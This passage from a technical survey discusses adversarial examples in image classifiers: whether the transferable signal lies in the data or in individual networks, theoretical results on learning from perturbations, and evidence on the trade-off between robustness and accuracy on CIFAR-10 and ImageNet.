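Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, left out the perturbations. He trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it then classified 63.1% of the test images correctly. He collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong and labelled each with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on ordinary test images.

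The same method worked with images from an unrelated task. A network with 99.1% accuracy on MNIST assigned digit labels to the pictures in FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothes, so it might label a dress "8". A new network trained on the clothes with these labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. Wallace concludes that both results are forms of distillation, because the labels leak information about the first network, and that the relabelling experiment is too.

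In Wallace's sets, however, nobody altered the images to suit the first network, so the second network learns about the first only through the labels. The labels of the class-shifted set follow from the original classes by a fixed rule and contain no information about the first network, so anything the second network learns about the first must come from the perturbations.

Nakkiran derives a practical consequence from this by renaming the classes. An adversary could leave every CIFAR-10 label correct and change each training image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. Based on the original figures, a network trained on these images would assign 43.7% of ordinary images to the class one place away from the correct one in the list.

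Engstrom and colleagues accept the term distillation if it means that the second network learns the first one's features rather than copying its weights. A half-trained network might classify a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often appear against green backgrounds. A new network trained on this mistake would associate green with frogs, which helps on ordinary images. In that sense, ordinary training also distils the features that human labellers used. A feature would help on the test images only if it predicted the class, whichever network it came from.

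A small example from Wallace shows why it matters to test on new images. He scattered 32 points over a square, gave them random labels, and trained a small network until it gave the right label for every point. He then trained a second network on adversarial examples made for the first, and it gave the original label for 23 of the 32 points. Because the labels were random, the second network can only have learned what the first had memorised. On new points with random labels, both would be right half the time. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on images that neither network had trained on, so memorised labels could not help.

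Another possibility is that enough examples consistent with a network's outputs determine the whole network, whatever the examples contain. This can happen with a linear classifier, which has few adjustable weights. Engstrom and colleagues reply that deep networks are far more flexible, and cite Milli and colleagues' failure to reconstruct an 18-layer network from its outputs on random noise. Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations are a better counterexample. The attacked network gives nearly all of the perturbed images their new labels, as it does after ordinary PGD, but a new network trained on those images and labels learns almost nothing about the true classes.

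The relabelling experiment is a form of distillation, but that doesn't mean the signal lies in the trained model rather than the data. The first network learned from correctly labelled photographs, and the patterns it passed on also helped classify new photographs.

### A theory of learning from perturbations

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a second network can learn from such examples under certain conditions. Their network has one hidden layer and trains for an unlimited time on two classes, with labels yₙ = +1 or −1. The training images xₙ must be nearly orthogonal, which means that multiplying any two of them pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives almost zero. Write ⟨xₙ, z⟩ for this sum when the second image is a new image z. An earlier result by Frei and colleagues then gives the network's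 answer as the sign of

s(z) = Σ λₙ · yₙ · ⟨xₙ, z⟩

where the λₙ are positive weights. Every training image in effect votes for its own label, and images that resemble z have more influence.

The worst ℓ2 perturbation of this score is ε·S/‖S‖ for one target class and −ε·S/‖S‖ for the other, where S = Σ λₙ·yₙ·xₙ is the weighted sum of all the training images. A single perturbation can therefore contain information about the whole training set while looking like noise.

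A second network trained on the perturbed images has a score with two parts:

(effect of the mislabelled images) + ε · s(z)/‖S‖

The second part always has the same sign as the first network's score. If the target labels are random, the mislabelled images mostly cancel out. For a test image that slightly resembles all N training images, their effect is at most of order d/N, while the perturbations' effect is of order d/√N, where d is the number of pixel values. With 10,000 images, the perturbations have about 100 times as much influence, apart from constant factors. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

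Kumano and colleagues also cover perturbations added to random noise, which has no background detail that could reveal the class. Networks trained only on this perturbed noise classified natural images accurately.

The near-orthogonality condition is very strict. For images of equal length, it requires the cosine of the angle between any two to be below 1/(3N), where N is the number of training images. For a training set the size of CIFAR-10, that is 1/150,000. Even two images of random noise typically have a cosine of about 0.018 in absolute value. The proof also requires the perturbation budget to shrink as the training set grows.

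#### Any data, but very wide networks

A later paper by Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), drops both conditions by allowing any data distribution and using an ordinary one-step gradient attack. But it assumes a hidden layer so wide that the weights barely move during training. The required width grows at least with the square of the number of pixel values, though about 100 units were enough in the experiments with Gaussian data.

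For the simplest loss they consider, the perturbation of image xₙ is roughly parallel to

Σ yₖ · Φ(xₙ, xₖ) · xₖ

With the usual activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs, Φ is the probability that a randomly initialised hidden unit is active for both images. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of all the training images, but now with more weight on those that activate the same units as xₙ.

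Kumano and colleagues prove that a second network trained on the perturbations alone will probably give the same answer as the first for a new image z, under two conditions. They derive a formula that approximates each network's score, and the two formulas' values for z must have the same sign and both be far enough from zero. A related theorem covers training on the perturbed images themselves.

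Requiring the same sign nearly assumes the conclusion, but it is still a substantive condition. If Φ had the same value for every pair of images, both formulas would be positive multiples of Σ yₖ·⟨xₖ, z⟩, so their signs would always agree. The two networks can therefore disagree only where differences in Φ matter or where the scores are too close to zero.

Neither theory requires the data to contain a predictive feature. If the labels were random, the first network would learn a weighted sum of arbitrary images. The perturbations would transfer that sum to the second network, which would then largely agree with the first, but both would be at chance on new images. The theorems establish only that the networks agree. This explains how a network can learn anything from images that seem mislabelled, but its accuracy on new photographs has to come from patterns in the data.

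The theory also leaves open whether the patterns are robust or non-robust, which Kumano and colleagues say they don't consider. If Φ were constant and the classes equally common, the perturbation would be parallel to the difference between the two classes' average images. That difference is usually a coarse pattern, and perhaps a robust one, so the theorem for random targets may partly describe the leakage that Goh measured. Kumano and colleagues discuss flipped labels, the two-class version of the class-shifted set, only under the added assumption that standard classifiers concentrate on non-robust features. That assumption is close to what Ilyas and colleagues wanted the class-shifted set to demonstrate.

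### Transfer between network designs

In the pooling model, perturbations transfer because every classifier relies on the same weak features. Ilyas and colleagues derived a more specific prediction for real networks from this idea. They made a class-shifted set by attacking ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, and trained five network designs on it. A design that learns well from this set presumably picks up the same fragile patterns as ResNet-50, so when trained on ordinary images, it should also be easy to fool with perturbations made for ResNet-50. As predicted, designs that were more accurate after training on the class-shifted set were also more vulnerable to transferred attacks.

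Five designs can support only a rough claim. If the two measurements were unrelated, they would rank five designs identically once in 120 times, so a clean trend is unlikely to be luck. But its strength remains very uncertain, since even a measured correlation of 0.9 over five independent points would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.99.

The designs aren't fully independent either, since some are probably more closely related to ResNet-50 than others. Related designs might share faults as well as useful patterns, and shared faults would also increase transfer. But shared faults alone wouldn't raise accuracy on ordinary test images, so the trend is still evidence for patterns that predict the class. All five points also depend on the same source network, ResNet-50, and anything unusual about it could have affected every one of them.

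Nakkiran avoided the problem of related designs by using 18-layer networks throughout and changing the perturbations. New networks learned about the true classes only from the perturbations that transferred. He tested just two attacks of each kind, so his results show the direction of the relationship but not its shape.

#### Which networks make the best source

In the experiments in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, perturbations made for a network with slight adversarial training transferred much better than those made for a standard network. If transfer depended only on how freely the source network uses fragile patterns, the standard network should have been the better source. Part of a perturbation made for a standard network therefore seems to exploit something that other networks don't share.

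That part could be a fault or a fragment that the other networks happened not to learn, so the result fits both views. The result is harder to explain if every standard network learns the same fragile patterns.

Transfer also depends on the training method. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, attacks on networks trained with labels rarely fooled networks trained without them. Training without labels puts less pressure on a network to learn a faint pattern that predicts the class, so this result is expected under both the shortcut view and the data view. It is also compatible with the fault view if networks with the same objective tend to develop the same faults, as they did in the artificial task with a ring of classes.

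### Sorting perturbations one at a time

The relabelling and transfer experiments give averages over many images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, developed a measure that sorts individual perturbations. For each network they attack, they train four more of the same design from different random starting weights. They average the four networks' predicted probabilities for the original image, do the same for the perturbed image, and calculate

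(distance between the two averaged predictions) / (typical distance for natural images of the original and target classes)

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. A score of 1 means the perturbation changes the copies' predictions as much as replacing the image with a real one from the target class would, and a score near zero means it hardly changes them. Crawford and colleagues treat a high score as a sign that the perturbation alters features of the data, and call perturbations with very low scores *adversarial bugs*.

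#### Do low scores indicate faults?

To check the measure, they used Nakkiran's method to make perturbations that don't affect the copies, and trained new networks on relabelled images. These are the accuracies on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images:

| Perturbations | Random targets | Class-shifted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Made not to affect the copies | 11.3% | 7.8% |

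The perturbations in Nakkiran's original experiment may contain faint evidence for the original class. The result for random targets answers this doubt. With random targets, the original class has no fixed relation to the label, so this evidence should mostly cancel out, but accuracy was still barely above guessing.

Crawford and colleagues also applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to the adversarial examples. At an ℓ∞ budget of 16 brightness steps, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label after these changes. Of the examples made not to affect the copies, only 3.9% kept it, and the attacked network returned to the correct class for 85.7%. In plots of the loss around individual images, the low-scoring examples sat in narrow dips, while the loss around the high-scoring ones was about as smooth as it was around natural images.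 They cite two earlier groups that had separately linked smooth surroundings to better transfer.

#### How the proportions change with the budget

The next table shows the share of successful perturbations that score below 0.10 for CIFAR-10 networks under a 100-step PGD attack. A dash means that Crawford and colleagues report no share for that budget.

| ℓ∞ budget, in brightness steps | Standard training | Adversarial training |
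|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | – |
| 3 | 39.6% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | 3.5% |

With very small changes, most successful attacks on the standard network hardly affected its copies. At 8 steps, a common budget for CIFAR-10, nearly all successful attacks affected the copies too. On SVHN, the share of successful attacks on the standard network that hardly affected its copies fell from 34.7% at 3 steps to 10.3% at 8 and 1.2% at 16.

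No natural cutoff separates the two kinds. At a budget of 1 step on CIFAR-10, 23.1% of the successful perturbations scored below 0.01, 51.4% below 0.05 and 64.3% below 0.10. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds lie on a continuous scale.

Far fewer attacks succeed on an adversarially trained network than on a standard one, so the high percentages for adversarial training don't mean that it leaves a network with many faults. At 3 steps, low-scoring perturbations alone fooled the standard network on roughly 38% of test images. At the same budget, the adversarially trained network misclassified only about 17% under attack, including the 12% it got wrong without any attack.

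These proportions describe what PGD finds, not which weaknesses a network has. Nakkiran's attack found faults specific to one network near almost every image, even at a budget of 8 steps, but ordinary PGD does not stop when it reaches such a fault. It keeps raising the target class's score as far as its steps and budget allow, and can add patterns that other networks also use. The combined perturbation then gets a high score, even if the fault alone would have changed the answer.

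The copies also have the same design, training images and training method as the attacked network. If all five share a fault, the measure counts it as a feature of the data. If only the attacked network has learned a genuine fragment, such as the texture of a dog's nose, the measure counts a change to it as a bug. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may fail where training runs vary a lot. A further check would be to train new networks only on the low-scoring perturbations that ordinary PGD finds at small budgets. If many of these alter genuine fragments, the new networks should learn something about real images.

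#### Fragile features in the robustified set

Crawford and colleagues also used the measure to examine why networks trained on robustified images are less robust than adversarially trained ones. At 8 steps, the network trained on robustified images had 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. If faults specific to one network caused this gap, most successful perturbations should have had low scores, but only 9.6% scored below 0.10.

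They then used the new network's features to build another set of images in the same way. The visible content of these images no longer matched their labels, just as in the control set made from a standard network. The new network apparently relied on fragile patterns, even though its training images came from a robust network. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features are partly made up of useful fragile ones, so standard training can separate them again. This agrees with the fragment view. It also means that a dataset alone doesn't determine which of its patterns a network will use.

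### Reducing the faults without changing the data

If both causes are real, it should be possible to reduce one and leave the other. Crawford and colleagues tried this with *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), which trains a network to keep its loss low even after the worst small change to its weights:

min over w of E[ max over ‖e‖ < ρ of L(w + e, x, y) ]

Here w stands for the weights, e is a change to them, and ρ limits the size of e. Adversarial training has the same form but changes the image instead of the weights.

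On CIFAR-10, SAM reduced the share of successful perturbations that scored below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8% at a budget of 1 step, and from 39.6% to 16.2% at 3 steps. Robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1% at 1 step, but only from 3.7% to 7.5% at 3 steps. On SVHN, the share of low-scoring perturbations fell from 34.7% to 0.2% at 3 steps.

Crawford and colleagues then looked for the smallest perturbations that work through features the copies share. They built each perturbation from the copies' gradients and checked whether it fooled the network itself. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 length of these perturbations was 0.38 with standard training, 0.38 with SAM and 1.61 with adversarial training. SAM therefore removed many faults specific to one network but did not make the shared patterns harder to reverse.

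These results are hard to explain by a single cause. If perturbations exploited only faults of individual networks, reducing those faults should have made the network harder to fool in general, and new networks trained on the class-shifted set should have learned nothing about the true classes. If perturbations exploited only patterns that every network learns from the data, Nakkiran's attack should have failed, and there should have been no low-scoring perturbations for SAM to remove.

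All three kinds of evidence are consistent with the signal lying partly in the data and partly in the trained model. At the perturbation sizes researchers usually use, standard attacks mostly alter patterns that networks trained with labels share, and at least some of these patterns predict the class on new images. Each network also has sharp faults of its own, which matter most when the attacker can make only very small changes or deliberately seeks changes that don't transfer to other networks. The robustified images suggest that some of the shared patterns may be fragments of visible features.

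The least certain part of this account is how much of the shared signal predicts the class. Networks with the same design and training data could share interference between features as well as useful patterns, and none of these experiments measures the two separately. Interference cannot be the whole explanation, given the accuracy of networks trained on class-shifted images, but it could still contribute substantially.

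## Whether giving up the weak correlations must cost accuracy

Standard attacks alter at least some patterns that predict the class on new images, so a classifier that ignores those patterns loses evidence. Its accuracy falls only if nothing else in the image supplies the same evidence. One position is that the weak correlations carry information that no robust feature has, so accuracy and robustness conflict. The other is that an accurate, robust classifier exists, but researchers lack the data or training methods to find it.

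Tsipras and colleagues defend the first position. They point out that people are less accurate than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. So people may not be the counterexample they seem to be, even though they classify images well and tiny changes rarely fool them.

### A fragile feature that costs nothing to give up

Ilyas and colleagues think that perturbations reverse real evidence about the class, but this doesn't commit them to the first position. They describe a case with two features in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, yet standard training finds a different one that is accurate but not robust.

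An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose y·x₁ is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and y·x₂, independently, between 0.05 and 0.15. The sign of either feature then always gives the right label. A linear classifier that minimises the squared error weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, so x₂ gets ten times the weight of x₁. This classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered examples, but an adversary who can change each feature by 0.2 can make it misclassify 68% of them. The same adversary cannot flip the sign of x₁, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is always right, with or without an attack.

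Here the fragile feature is useful but redundant. In the pooling model, the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time and the weak features correct nearly all of those errors, so giving them up lowers accuracy. We can't use the relabelled training sets to tell the two cases apart, because fragile patterns predict the label in both.

### What adversarial training cost in 2018

Tsipras and colleagues measured the cost on CIFAR-10. Their network with standard training classified 92.20% of unaltered test images correctly. They compared it with networks trained against PGD at several ℓ∞ budgets:

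| Budget, in brightness steps | Standard accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

At 8 steps, standard accuracy fell by almost 13 points and robust accuracy rose by 42. Training on a mixture of unaltered and perturbed images regained about five points of standard accuracy, bringing it to 84.72%, but lowered robust accuracy by about four points, to 37.56%.

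Adversarial training did not always reduce standard accuracy. On MNIST, training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 gave a standard accuracy of 99.36%, compared with 99.31% for standard training, a difference of five test images. Accuracy fell noticeably only at a budget of 0.3, to 97.37%.

Tsipras and colleagues also varied the number of training images. With few images, adversarial training raised standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As the number grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually the standard network became more accurate. The first position explains this well. In a small training set, many weak correlations are due to chance, so a network loses little accuracy by ignoring them all. As the set grows, the real ones become easier to learn, and ignoring them lowers accuracy more. But the experiment used no more images than the existing datasets contain, so it doesn't show what would happen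 with far more data.

### How far the gap has closed

By 2024 the gap in standard accuracy between robust and ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 was much smaller. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a network with 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at the same budget of 8 steps. This network was more accurate on unaltered images than the non-robust network of 2018. Ordinary networks had also improved, to nearly 100%, so the gap was about six points, half of what it had been. This comparison is rough because the networks and their training data differed. Robust accuracy was 32 points higher than in 2018, even though it was measured with AutoAttack, which usually finds slightly more errors than PGD.

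The network trained on 300 million synthetic images from generative models, 6,000 times as many as CIFAR-10's training set contains. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, partly because attacking every image makes each step take about nine times as much computation. With this data and computation, the network beat the previous record by about three points.

To estimate how much further this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which can be written as

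loss = A/Nᵃ + B·(1 + F)ᵇ/Dᶜ + E·(1 + F)ᵏ

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. F measures how much the synthetic images differ statistically from real ones, and is zero if they match. The other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the third remains. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect synthetic images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites the same plateau.

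Bartoldson and colleagues also put human performance at around 90%, and estimate that a network would need about 10³⁰ operations to match it, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used. Extrapolating this far is very uncertain, and the estimate assumes that training methods and network designs stay the same.

The plateau is poor evidence that robust classifiers lack information. In a small study, people labelled only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because the attack had changed some images so much that the original label no longer fitted. An image of 32 by 32 pixels contains little detail, so changing each pixel by 8 steps can make a horse look like something else. A classifier that agreed with human judgement would therefore score below 100% on this test. The comparison also favours people, because the attack targeted the network and not them.

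Some of the remaining loss of accuracy may come from the order of training, not just from the data. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on unaltered images before switching to adversarial training. They report that this gave better standard accuracy than adversarial training throughout, with similar or better robust accuracy, and used 8 to 25% fewer training resources.

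I think the shrinking gap supports the second position only moderately, because a permanent loss of a few points of accuracy would fit the same figures.

### Classes that lie far apart

The main theoretical argument for the second position starts from the distances between images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for the closest pair of images from different classes in each of four datasets. They used the ℓ∞ distance:

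| Dataset | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training image | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |

In every dataset, the closest two images from different classes are more than twice the perturbation budget apart, so no perturbed image can be within the budget of images from two classes. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

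Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever this holds for all possible images of the classes. The classifier measures the distance from an image to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class. If the CIFAR-10 figure held for all possible images, an unaltered cat image would be at distance zero from the cats and at least 54 brightness steps from every other class. After a perturbation of 8 steps, it would be at most 8 steps from the cats and at least 46 from the other classes, so the classifier would still answer "cat".

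This classifier requires every possible image of a cat, but a training set contains only a few thousand. With only the training images, it becomes nearest-neighbour classification, and a new cat image may well be closer to some picture of a truck than to any of the training cats. This can happen despite the distances between classes, which show that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, but not how to classify a new picture correctly.

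The measured distances are also weaker evidence than they seem, because two images count as far apart if just one pixel value differs a lot, which is probably true of almost any two photographs.

Data from the pooling model would pass the same test. Among 50,000 examples, the closest pair from opposite classes would differ by about 3.8 in at least one feature. That is 35 times the adversary's shift of 0.108, yet Theorem 2.1 rules out a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust on this distribution. The two classes overlap, because a normal distribution can produce any value, but the overlap would not show up in a dataset of realistic size.

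Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets, not the underlying distributions. They argue that close pairs must be rare because the test sets contain none, and that high accuracy and robustness on those test sets should therefore be possible. A classifier with high accuracy and robustness also exists for any single test set from the pooling model, but it would have to be fitted to the examples in that set and would fail on new ones.

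Yang and colleagues' experiments give more practical support to the second position. The training methods that produced the most robust networks also left large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed these gaps for two of the methods and improved both standard and robust accuracy on test images. Some of the loss of accuracy therefore came from how the networks learned. They leave open how to train a network that closes the gap completely.

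### Why a robust classifier can exist and still be out of reach

A robust classifier may need more training images than an accurate one. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove this for the Gaussian classes described earlier, where the number of images needed for robustness grows with the square root of the number of pixels. They show that no training algorithm or type of classifier avoids this gap, and they found a similar gap on popular image datasets.

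Ilyas and colleagues suggest that adversarial training requires more images because it discards the fragile features, leaving less usable information in each image. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of the subject, reports that the number of images needed for robustness depends on the distribution, so the square-root rule doesn't necessarily carry over to photographs.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves a more extreme result. For any size of training set, there is a family of data distributions for which:

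- some classifier has 100% robust accuracy
- a simple learning method always finds a linear classifier with 100% standard accuracy
- every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

In the construction, the sign of one number always gives the label, but an adversary can tamper with that number. The other numbers also determine the label, through a rule from an enormous set of possible rules. There are too few training examples to identify the rule.

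For instance, suppose every image shows one of a million clearly different symbols, each assigned to one of two classes by a coin toss, and a faint mark in the corner also gives the class. Because the symbols are far apart, a complete list of them and their classes would be a perfect robust classifier. But 50,000 random training images would show only about 5% of the symbols. A classifier that ignored the mark would have to guess for the rest and would be right about 52% of the time. One that used the mark would be right every time until an adversary changed it. Giving up the mark would therefore lower accuracy by about 48 points.

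Photographs are not this arbitrary. A network that has seen many cats can recognise the shape of a new one, because cats resemble each other. The theorem is therefore of little use for estimating how much data CIFAR-10 would need, but it does show that a robust classifier can exist even when no amount of effort would find it with the data available.

### Unaltered images that robust networks classify better

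Weak correlations can also mislead a network without any adversary. In *Natural Jammers*, a paper from October, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 unaltered validation images of ImageNet. At an ℓ2 training budget of 1, the results were:

| Which network was right | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 33,071 | 66.14% |
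| Only the standard network | 5,002 | 10.00% |
| Only the adversarially trained network | 2,140 | 4.28% |
| Neither | 9,787 | 19.57% |

Zhang and colleagues use the name *Jammed Set* for the 2,140 images that only the adversarially trained network classified correctly. They think that fragile features in these images point to the wrong class and override the visible evidence. Across 17 adversarially trained networks with different designs and budgets, the set contained 3.1% to 5.3% of the images.

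These images don't contradict the first position, because evidence that usually helps can still mislead in particular cases. The standard network was right in more than twice as many of the disagreements as the other network, and its overall accuracy was 76.15%, compared with 70.4%.

It is less clear that fragile features caused the errors. Two standard networks with different random starting weights would also disagree about some images, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often. Their figures suggest that this ordinary disagreement could account for much of the set. For ResNet-50, the set's share rose from 3.61% at a training budget of 3 to 4.28% at 1 and 4.63% at 0.5. If fragile features were the main cause, networks with smaller training budgets should correct fewer of these errors, because they still use more of those features. They corrected more, though part of the increase may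 reflect their higher overall accuracy.

#### The proposed mechanism

Zhang and colleagues propose that high-frequency detail misleads the standard network only when it lines up with the rest of its own image, which they call *spectral-spatial locking*. When they tested this by removing waves with more than 50 cycles across the image, the standard network classified 31.8% of the Jammed Set correctly.

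This is less impressive than it sounds, because the network was by definition wrong on every image in the set, so no change could lower its accuracy there. Many of the images were probably borderline cases. Cropping 2% from the edges, which doesn't single out high frequencies, moved 738 of the 2,140 images out of the set and 873 others into it. The filter also did more harm than good overall. It cut the standard network's accuracy to 85.1% on the images that both networks had classified correctly, losing about 4,900 images there while gaining about 680 in the Jammed Set.

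The main causal test combined the high frequencies of a jammed image with the low frequencies of an image that both networks had classified correctly. If the high frequencies alone were enough to produce the wrong class, the combined image should often be assigned that class too. This happened in only 0.17% of cases, close to the 0.1% expected from picking one of the 1,000 classes at random.

The test is good evidence against a pattern that misleads the network wherever it appears, but much weaker evidence for locking. Fine detail from one photograph rarely fits the outlines of another, so even helpful detail might not lead the network to predict its original class after a transplant. Testing that would require the same transplant with detail from correctly classified images. Zhang and colleagues' only comparison was to put a jammed image back together from its own frequencies. The network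 kept its wrong answer 99.9% of the time, but this procedure just recreates the original image.

The Jammed Set also depends heavily on the network. For two network designs, usually less than 15% of the images in their combined Jammed Sets appeared in both. So most of these images are not misleading in themselves, and a different standard network would often classify them correctly.

### What the attacker may change

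How much accuracy a classifier loses by becoming robust depends on which perturbations it has to withstand. In Tsipras and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, raising the ℓ∞ limit from 2 steps to 8 increased the loss of standard accuracy from under 3 points to almost 13. At a small ℓ2 limit of 0.08, the loss was only 0.4 points.

Restricting which features an attacker can alter has a similar effect. If the adversary in the pooling model can alter only half of the 3,072 weak features, a classifier can ignore that half and combine the other 1,536 with the strong feature. It is then right about 99.4% of the time, with or without an attack. If the adversary can alter all the weak features, a classifier with the same standard accuracy has at most about 12% robust accuracy.

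Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to road signs in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*. An American stop sign is an octagon, and if an attacker changed its shape, people would no longer recognise it as a stop sign. Their system therefore predicts the shape first, then chooses only among signs with that shape. If the shape prediction is correct, no sticker can make the system classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, because the two have different shapes.

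Chandrasekaran and colleagues used lidar, which measures shape with laser light, for the first stage of their two-stage design. Stickers that fooled an image classifier did not change a stop sign's octagonal shape in the lidar data. The researchers report that the design improved both robustness and accuracy on road signs and on identifying speakers by voice.

These gains don't show that the conflict disappears for a classifier that uses only pixels. Lidar adds a strong feature that the camera image lacks, and in the pooling model a better strong feature also raises the cap on robust accuracy. The defence also relies on the attacker being unable to tamper with the lidar reading. Chandrasekaran and colleagues themselves say it is too strong to assume an attacker has no access to an added feature.

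Real attackers may also have more freedom than the usual budgets allow. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* describes earlier work showing that changing the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 images while preserving their brightness can reduce a network's accuracy to below 10%. A classifier that had to withstand such changes could hardly use colour, even where colour is good evidence of the class. Bartoldson and colleagues want to narrow the test by counting only perturbed images that still fit their original labels.
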